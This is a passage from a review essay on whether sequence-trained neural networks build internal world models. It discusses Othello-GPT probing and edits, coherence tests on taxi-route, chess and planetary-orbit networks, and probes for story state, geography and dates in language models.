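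The chess result shows that a usable board representation doesn't depend on random training games. It also supports Karvonen's suspicion about the amount of data, but doesn't confirm it, because the Othello and chess networks differ in other ways. Li and colleagues had about 180 times as many random training games as championship ones. If they had also trained a network on a random set as small as the championship set, they could have measured how much of the difference was due to quantity.

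### Were the probes only reading legal moves?

The LessWrong post *Large language models learn to represent the world* raised an objection to *Emergent World Representations* that the post's author admitted being unable to refute. According to the objection, the legal moves in most positions reveal a good deal about the board. Any network that predicts legal moves well must contain information about which moves are legal, and a probe could use that information to reconstruct most of the squares. An edit that appeared to change the board would then change only the list of legal moves, and the predictions would change accordingly. The probes and edits would show only that the network plays legally.

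The premise is too strong, at least for the later part of a game. Suppose 20 squares are still empty. Each is either a legal move or not, so there are at most 2²⁰, about a million, possible sets of legal moves. The other 44 squares hold discs of either colour, which allows 2⁴⁴, about 18 trillion, arrangements. Many of those can't arise in play, but a list of legal moves still leaves a great deal undetermined. A probe that had only this list would often get squares wrong, and it would be hard to explain how Nanda's probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

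Nanda's edits are even harder to reconcile with the objection, because the direction for "D4 is mine" is the same in every position but its effect on the legal moves varies. If D5 holds an opponent's disc and D6 is empty, making D4 mine allows me to play on D6. If D5 is empty, it doesn't. A direction that meant "D6 is legal" would give the wrong result in the second case. For one fixed direction to work across a thousand positions, later parts of the network must combine the information about D4 with information about the surrounding squares. The objection also doesn't cover Karvonen's skill estimate, since legal moves depend only on the position and not on who is playing.

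The order of the network's computations gives less support to the simple account in which it works out the board first and then chooses moves from it. In the first half of the game, Nanda and colleagues usually found the complete board in an earlier layer than the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the board filled up. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Even then, it doesn't rely on shortcuts alone, because edits to its representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

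Some later experiments found that networks do favour the distinctions that matter for legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks trained on Othello rely on when they learn something new. They assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled lists of moves, and looked at how it labelled other lists. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without the earlier Othello training scored 0.708. Othello-GPT is also a transformer. A second score measured whether different boards received different labels, and training on Othello lowered it from 0.843 to 0.624.

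Networks trained on Othello were especially likely to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. These networks often got some squares wrong, but the boards they produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues describe the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to work out what could be played next.

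These results are compatible with the edits, which concern the task the network originally learned. Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves, but a network may represent a board without using it when trained on 100 examples of a new task. Its last layers have by then turned the board into a set of legal moves, which may be easier for further training to use. The objection therefore doesn't explain what the probes read, but it correctly identifies which information about the board is easiest for the networks to reuse. In a later review, the post's author called the Othello work good evidence that even small networks can build internal models, but had not followed the later literature closely.

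### Many local rules

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. In 2024, students in a programme run by Nanda examined individual neurons and found many narrow rules, as Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

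That rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to that stretch of the board, not to the same pattern two rows down. Other neurons respond to particular arrangements that make a move legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements, and the students found neurons in three of the network's layers that matched about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. They concluded that Othello-GPT probably works out the board with a large collection of rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general algorithm.

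Singh and colleagues automated the search by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a short decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Replacing such neurons with their decision trees left the network's predictions largely unchanged, whereas deleting them made its performance drop sharply.

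Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes one move legal. For moves away from the centre of the board, this removed more than nine-tenths of the move's probability in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help the network predict the moves that their pattern makes legal, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it. Other researchers have found one candidate, a mechanism that tracks changes of ownership across the whole board rather than applying local rules.

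Othello-GPT's design helps explain why it would learn this way. A person can replay a game one move at a time, but Othello-GPT passes through its eight layers only once per prediction, so it can't work through 60 steps in sequence. With 25 million weights for about a thousand patterns, it also has little need to use its weights sparingly.

Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets by adding circles to circles. She accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal, meaning that the network uses it, and relevant to the task. But she doubts that it is abstract or efficient, which her definition of a world model also requires. She thinks a network that relied on such rules couldn't adapt to Othello on a 10×10 board. That test would be unfair to Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares, but the A4 rule illustrates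 the same problem on the ordinary board. Someone who understood trapping would apply the idea anywhere, while the network seems to have learned it separately in many places. Mitchell concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models, and suspects that people form more abstract models partly because they can't remember thousands of special cases.

Othello-GPT evidently has a world model as well as rules of thumb, because its many rules read from and write to the same representation of the board. A single edit to the representation of square D4 changes the predictions for the moves that depend on it almost without error. If each rule kept its own record of D4, the edit would change only one record, and the predictions would contradict one another. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also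 finds common structure among the directions for different squares, which separate probes for each square would miss.

The network therefore has something close to a single representation of the current position, along with a patchwork of rules for updating it. This is a world model under the definition that requires an internal state that corresponds to the world and that the network uses, but it may not be one under Mitchell's stricter definition. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the students' result as showing that the network's world model is fragmented. That seems right about the update rules but too harsh about how the network represents the board.

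*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents future optimal moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. This shows that training can produce something more systematic than a collection of local rules. But Leela receives the board as input and learns to win, so the result isn't evidence about whether a network can discover a board from a list of moves.

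### How far a board resembles the world

The Othello and chess experiments show that a network trained to predict a sequence can learn to represent something the sequence never displays, and can use that representation to make its predictions. Next-token prediction can therefore produce more than surface statistics. Andrew Ng's inference from these results to large language models is less secure, because the game Othello-GPT learned has several convenient properties that the subjects of ordinary text lack.

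One difference between Othello transcripts and ordinary text is completeness. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process in which fixed rules turn each board and move into the next board, so the list of moves determines the position. Ordinary text leaves much more open, so a network that learns from it has to represent what is probable as well as what is certain. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) takes a step in this direction by extending this kind of experiment to poker, where players can't see one another's cards.

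Another is dense coverage, with about a billion moves on the same 64 squares. The network trained on championship games, which had less coverage, predicted illegal moves far more often, and even nonlinear probes misclassified more than 9% of its squares. Cao and colleagues note that, in a separate consistency test, this network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

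The errors of such a network are also hard to interpret. The LessWrong post first attributed the championship network's illegal moves to the network's size, but its author later decided that the small number of games was the more likely cause. A commenter on *Large language models learn to represent the world* pointed out that a network could have learned the rules perfectly and still choose illegal moves because it represented a disc incorrectly. In Othello, researchers can tell whether the rules or the board representation is at fault by reading the board from the activations and checking whether the chosen move would have been legal on it. To run the same check on a network's model of a marriage or a national economy, they would first need to know what to look for.

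## Tests of whether a network's world model is coherent

Researchers use probes and edits to look for a world model inside a network. They can also examine only what the network predicts and check whether those predictions all fit one consistent world. A network can predict accurately without having recovered the world that produced its data, and checking its predictions one at a time often won't reveal this.

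### Same place, same future

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues designed tests of this kind for worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. An automaton has a finite set of states, a list of moves, and a rule that, for each state and move, either gives the next state or makes the move illegal. On a street map, the states are intersections and the moves are turns. In Othello, the states are board positions.

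A network that gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one, after every possible sequence, has recovered the automaton completely. But a network whose moves are nearly always legal can still be far from recovering it. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A column becomes illegal only when it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

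The remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It implies that if two states are truly different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, since two Connect Four positions can allow the same moves for dozens of turns before a column fills up in one of them. The tests therefore use whole sequences instead of single moves.

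A square street grid with four corners is enough to show how these tests work. Two-way streets run along the north, east and south sides, but not the west side. Every trip starts at the northeast corner.

| Corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Northwest | east |
| Northeast | west, south |
| Southeast | west, north |
| Southwest | east |

The compression test compares the moves a network accepts after two routes to the same corner. "South, north" and "west, east" both lead back to the northeast corner, so the same continuations must be allowed after each. Suppose a network gives west and south a probability of 0.5 each after "south, north", but 0.005 and 0.995 after "west, east". Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, normally 0.01. This network fails on this pair because it accepts "west" after the first route but not the second, even though its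 most probable moves are all legal. The compression score is the share of pairs without such a disagreement.

The distinction test uses routes that end at different corners. "West" leads to the northwest corner and "south, west" to the southwest corner. East is the only legal next move from either corner, so distinguishing them takes a longer sequence such as "east, south", which is legal from the northwest corner but not from the southwest. *Recall* is the share of these distinguishing sequences that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

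A network might track only whether the taxi is on the left or the right side of the square, and always predict east on the left and west on the right. Its moves are all legal, and it passes the compression test because two routes to the same corner end on the same side. But its recall for the two left-hand corners is zero, because it doesn't track which street the taxi is on.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

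Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pick-up and drop-off points from taxi records and trained networks on lists of turns, each list starting with the ride's origin and destination. One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. Another was trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights.

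For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks generated were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The networks did much worse on the coherence tests. The last two columns of the table show how many routes stayed valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

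| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly. Its training routes had about 40 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of rides will include one. Nearly a third of its rides failed. A single detour was therefore apparently enough to make most rides with a detour fail, although the network only had to find some legal route from there to the destination.

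The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. For the network trained on random walks, they generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections. Where a route was valid, their program drew the real streets. Where the network took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added an imaginary street, choosing the one that fit the longest run of turns that followed. The finished map had streets labelled "northwest" that faced east, and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from valid routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than a good map with a few transcription errors.

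The compression test is stricter than it appears from its scores. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations and counted a single disagreement as failure. If disagreements were independent, disagreement in only 2.3% of continuations would produce a score of 0.50. The scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.0001 raises the random-walk network's compression score to 0.79 and barely affects its distinction scores. Lowering it to one in a million raises compression to 0.99 but reduces recall to 0.11, and no setting gives a perfect result.

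For the networks trained on shortest routes, a threshold also fails to separate illegal turns from legal but pointless ones, because both get probabilities near zero. The test routes were also random walks, unlike anything in these networks' training data. The compression scores therefore probably understate how coherent these networks' world models are, but these problems with the test don't explain the networks' failures after detours.

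### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached the opposite conclusion about its map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi as next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the network finish the trip with the right turn in at least one case.

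To test whether the network also represents streets, they wrote an intersection into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew the most. The correct neighbour's grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also has a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. After they removed the compass, the network still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

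Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to errors in how the network tracks the taxi's position on this map. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the representation of a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network then makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The map-drawing test made such errors more likely because its destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Even so, only 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. In cases where a moderately similar wrong intersection had become the most active, removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability of illegal turns by 80%.

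Many errors in tracking the taxi's position are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, so a network that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn. It can then recover the taxi's position from its record of where the taxi was a few moves earlier.

The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the taxi into unfamiliar conditions. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still almost always placed the ends of both routes at the same intersection.

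These results undermine the argument that the strange map shows an incoherent world model, at least for this network. The random errors in the control experiment poorly imitated the real ones, which depend on where the taxi is and how far it has to go. But the random-walk network was the best of the three, and its internal map is not evidence about the networks that failed after one detour. The map also falls short of a world model in the strong sense used by van Duijn and colleagues, which has to hold up in new situations.

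*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) suggests why networks like these can lack a compact record of the present state. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so next-token training doesn't require it to condense the past into a summary updated at each step. Older recurrent networks have to keep such a summary. In a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, a marker moved along a line of five positions. When learning new tasks, recurrent networks relied on the marker's position more consistently than a transformer did, although every network's top predictions were always legal.

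Teoh and colleagues therefore train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They prove that if a network does both perfectly, its internal state summarizes everything in the past that helps predict the future, and they report gains in tests of world modelling and planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* also changes the training objective and reports better compression and robustness to detours on the taxi routes. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the networks' training rather than from any limit on what networks can learn from sequences.

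### Othello and a seating puzzle

Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello networks in 2024 and got sharply different results. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' own choices, 97% of the first network's games stayed valid, compared with 5% of the second's.

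Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. Random play reaches all parts of the game, whereas people who are trying to win reach only a small part, and a network learns the structure that its data require. The random games were also far more numerous, which could be part of the explanation. But the taxi network trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

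The researchers also tested eight large language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" allow the same single arrangement, so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53.

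The test checked up to five further statements for each pair. If GPT-4's disagreements were independent, it would have contradicted itself on about 27% of those statements, which is a lot for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The result still shows that a model can solve a puzzle and judge the same situation differently when the description changes.

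### Planets without Newton

Planetary motion has no finite list of states, so in 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network a little further on a new task to see what it relies on. They also applied this method to Othello boards.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and converted the orbits into 20 billion tokens. A network with 109 million weights learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is perfect). They then tested whether it would apply Newton's law of gravitation,

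F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.

Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of new systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance. As a check, they ran the same search on a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

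The experiment shows that the network's skill at predicting orbits didn't help it work out forces in a Newtonian way. The search results aren't evidence that the network uses these formulas, because a search of this kind always returns something, and it returns nonsense when predictions follow no simple law.

The network may not have needed Newton's laws to predict orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could predict orbits very well by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks that seem to do this. They first found a more basic problem with the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this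 only roughly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token representations with an R² of about 0.86.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which kept small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The networks given more past positions also made better predictions.

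Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they haven't shown that the networks use the ellipses. But their result shows how a test for one world model can miss another. On Jacob Andreas's scale, a network that continues ellipses would be an orrery, not a simulator.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models the whole orbit and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law appears often in the text these models learned from, so they probably knew it but didn't recognise that it applied.

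### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

Average accuracy can hide rare failures, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tests chess networks for them. It calls a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move disproves soundness. The researchers trained 24 networks with 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. In ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

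An adversary then played White against each network from 1,000 openings, making only legal moves. The strongest adversary chose the move that made an illegal reply most probable. The network failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game.

No network was sound. Among those with ordinary next-token training, the strongest adversary succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40% against the one trained on 16 million human games. This reverses the ranking from Othello. But the lower figure overstated the second network's soundness, because the adversary succeeded in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The researchers think that a network trained on good play brings games back to familiar positions, where its world model is more accurate.

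More training data reliably reduced the failures. Training networks on all the legal moves in each position, instead of only the move played, also helped. For the networks trained on 10 million random games, this extended games against the strongest adversary from 52 moves to 81 on average. The networks were still not sound, and many of those trained this way broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data, even though the rules of chess are the same in longer games. Training a network to report the board alongside its next move made almost no difference.

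The researchers also tested whether the networks made illegal moves because they represented the board incorrectly. They used an adversary designed to make a probe misread the board, then checked whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board the probe read. For the network trained on human games, only 19% of illegal moves would have been legal on that board. Most of its illegal moves therefore can't be due to an error in the board the probe read.

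The paper infers that this board plays little causal role in the network's predictions. That inference is shakier because the probes read only the last layer. The successful edits to Othello-GPT started in earlier layers, and by the last layer a network may already have turned its board into a choice of move. A correct board followed by an illegal move also fits what Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network, which had a good map but used it unreliably.

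### Could a simplified world model fail these tests?

The tests compare a network with the true world, so failure is evidence that the network lacks a model that is both accurate and coherent. Someone who presumes only that the network has a simplified, partly wrong world model can accept all of these results.

Suppose a network's map of the four-corner grid is consistent but includes a nonexistent street on the left side of the square. The network passes the compression test. But it accepts "south" at the northwest corner, which lowers both of its distinction scores. It wrongly uses "south" to distinguish the northwest corner from the southwest, and it misses that "south" does distinguish the northeast corner from the northwest. All these errors come from one imaginary street, but you can't tell that from the scores alone.

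For the presumption to be testable, though, its defenders should say in advance which results would count against it. These experiments suggest some candidates.

One test is whether a single map, even a wrong one, predicts a network's errors better than a list of local rules does. Researchers could fit the best map to the network's routes, including any streets that don't exist, and compare its predictions with those of the rules on new routes. If no single map did better, that would be evidence that the network relies on a patchwork of local rules. Vafa and colleagues drew maps for all three taxi networks but did not use them to predict further errors.

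Editing a network's internal representations is another test, as it was for Othello-GPT's board. If changing how the network treats a bridge took a separate edit for each route across it, there would be no shared map to call simplified. Beckmann and colleagues' defence of the random-walk network is persuasive because an edit could have refuted it. They said that the network had lost track of its position, and strengthening the signal for its true position did make illegal turns less likely.

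The conditions under which a network fails also matter. A network that makes a mistake after 60 random chess moves may have a decent model that it can't apply in such strange positions. That explanation is less plausible for the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, which usually failed after one ordinary detour. A driver with even a rough map of Manhattan can get back on course after a wrong turn. The probes show that these networks represent the taxi's position, so they have a world model in the weak sense, but they are the most likely of the networks tested here to have no usable map of the streets.

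Most of these networks were small by current standards and learned a single task, so their failures may not carry over to large language models. *From Word to World* (2025) tested large language models on predicting the next state of text-based environments and found strong evidence that they can act as simulators, though their reliability depended on the environment's complexity and how much of it the training had covered. The same caution about size applies to the successes in Othello, because the taxi network with the good internal map had 1.5 billion weights, about sixty times as many as Othello-GPT.

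## Evidence from inside models trained on ordinary text

Books and web pages don't describe a single world, so researchers studying models trained on them have to choose what to look for, such as the latitude of a city or the contents of a box in a story. These models compute thousands of activations for every token, so a probe can find traces of many things in them, but those traces often reveal little about the network.

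### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a formal test. An observation function α turns the state of the world, *w*, into the network's input. The network's first stage, *f*₁, turns that input into activations, and its second stage, *f*₂, turns the activations into the output.

A world model is a simplified description of *w* that one can reach by two routes. A modelling function φ gives the description directly from the world. The other route goes through the network: observe the world, run the first stage and apply a probe *g* to the activations. The network contains the world model if both routes give the same answer:

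φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Their example is the network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron indicated whether a review was favourable. Here *w* includes the reviewer and her feelings, α is the process of writing and collecting the review, and the description is her overall sentiment. A person who labels reviews serves as φ, and *g* only reads the value of one neuron. The routes agree if the neuron matches the person's labels.

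Both φ and *g* have to be simple. Otherwise every network would contain a world model of everything, because one could pick any *g* and define φ as its output. For *g*, "simple" usually means linear. For φ, the best available standard is often that a person can understand it.

Even simple functions can agree for trivial reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. If a prompt gives the temperature as 21 degrees, a probe that reads 21 from the activations shows only that they still contain the input. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable has to represent sentiment, but the Amazon network only had to predict the next character.

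A world model is *causal* if the second stage uses it. In the complete version of this condition, the world model alone determines the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT. In the weaker version, the world model only has to determine some aspect of the output. The sentiment neuron meets this weaker condition, because fixing its value changed the tone of the text, even though it doesn't determine the next character.

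Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so a good approximation counts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that accuracy well above chance can show that a network does more than memorise superficial statistics. They add that the network may still combine a world model with assorted heuristics, as Othello-GPT seems to. An approximate match is therefore evidence that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour. The criteria do not require the network to simulate what happens next, so on Jacob Andreas's scale a network that meets them has a map.

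### Keeping track of a story

Suppose a story describes a chest that contains only a key, and then continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, but the reader has to infer this. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether two language models, BART and T5, represent consequences like this one. Both models had already learned from large collections of ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further on one of two narrow kinds of text, either instructions for pouring, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid or text adventure games.

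A linear probe predicted the final state of each beaker or game object from the activations at the words that mention it. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were completely right. For networks with no training on ordinary text, the figures are the best from several designs.

| Source of the answer | Beakers | Game objects | Whole game scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, with both kinds of training | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
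| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on the narrow subject only | 62.8 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5 did nearly as well on single beakers and objects without any training on the narrow subject, so most of its ability came from ordinary text. But a probe on random weights got 64.9% of beakers right, and the trained model removed only about 30% of the remaining errors. The trained model got every beaker in a scene right just 14.3% of the time.

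The intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers wrote two texts with the same opening description. The first text ended by draining beaker A and the second by draining beaker B. They ran each model on both texts, then copied the activations for beaker B's description from the second run into the first. Neither text left both beakers empty, but the share of the model's next instructions that were consistent with both being empty rose from 38% to 75% for T5 and from 20% to 58% for BART.

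This meets the weaker causal condition. The comparison with random weights supports the claim that the model learned the representation. The output is an instruction, which doesn't list what the beakers contain. Word associations alone could hardly produce the representation, because "pour the first beaker into the second" and "pour the second beaker into the first" contain the same words but have opposite results. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count it as a local world model, since nobody showed that it operates on other kinds of text.

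What a model leaves out may depend on its task. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li, Cao and Cheung had models rearrange objects in a row of containers. The model read the current and desired arrangements and had to list the steps, which were moving left or right, picking up an object and putting it down. A full record of which container holds what would let the model predict the result of any step, but it needs much less to choose steps well, such as which object to handle next and where it is.

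In one version of the task, Mistral, an open model with 7 billion weights, succeeded 2% of the time before further training and 92% afterwards. Li, Cao and Cheung then used nonlinear probes on the activations at the latest token and scored the probes from 0 (informed guessing) to 100 (perfect). In the trained Mistral, the direction of the next object scored 92 and the model's own location 99, but the contents of all the containers scored only 9. They also trained a Llama 2 model on a variant in which it sometimes had to paint objects. The score for the colours of nearby objects rose from 0 in the ordinary version to 38 in this one.

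This fits Yildirim and Paul's proposal that a network models only as much of the world as its tasks require. But a model can also keep information at tokens before the latest one. When Li, Cao and Cheung probed the words for the objects in a trained Llama 2 model, the contents of the containers scored 96. A transformer can draw on those activations later, so the contents were still available to the model. The prompt states many of these locations outright, so it is doubtful how much of that score reflects anything learned. The researchers also made no edits, so their scores show which facts the model brings together when it chooses a step, but not whether it uses them.

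### Places and dates

The location of Paris is the same across millions of documents, unlike the world of a story, which lasts for a few paragraphs. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with other datasets. They then used linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each person's year of death, from the activations at the last token of the name.

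For names they hadn't seen, the probes of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death. R² was 0.86 for a separate set of places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City. Smaller models did worse on every dataset. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the location in the prompt also helped little, which suggests that the model retrieves the location whenever it reads the name.

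Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the probe itself could produce such a map. Even if the model represented only which country each place is in, a linear probe could learn coordinates for each country from its training labels and place every town at the centre of its country, and the result would look like a map.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true position than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional memberships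 that crosses national borders could also produce it. For example, if a model represents Bolivia as South American and Andean, a probe could estimate its rough location from those memberships alone.

They also looked for signs that the model uses this information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed the value of one "time neuron" while the model completed a sentence that gave the year a particular song, film or book was written but stopped at "19". Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting the last word of a statement that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. This was the largest effect they found for this neuron.

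These experiments meet the weaker causal condition, but only for something that correlates with place or date. They don't show that the model uses coordinates, because it can encode that Etna is in Europe without encoding where Europe is. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only to have found ingredients of a world model.

### Maps already present in the words

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg include Gurnee and Tegmark's result among those that need more work before anyone can say a language model has learned a world model, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

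*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where such maps come from. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the same holds for words about times. The paper proves that in simple models of word meaning, this pattern is enough to produce the geometry that researchers keep finding, in which places lie on a curved sheet, recurring times such as the months form a circle, and historical dates form an open curve. Linear probes can recover coordinates or dates from these shapes. Larger language models show the same shapes.

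Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the Llama 2 result this could explain. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers, computed once for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. No network processes the name, and a name of several words gets the average of their vectors. These vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

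Names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine thousands of such indirect clues to estimate where a place is.

Averaged word vectors don't distinguish between people or places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried a single vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it shares links with. The table compares the median errors of these methods with those of two language models, on names that have an article vector.

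| Source of the prediction | R² for latitude / longitude | Error in place | R² for year of death | Error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

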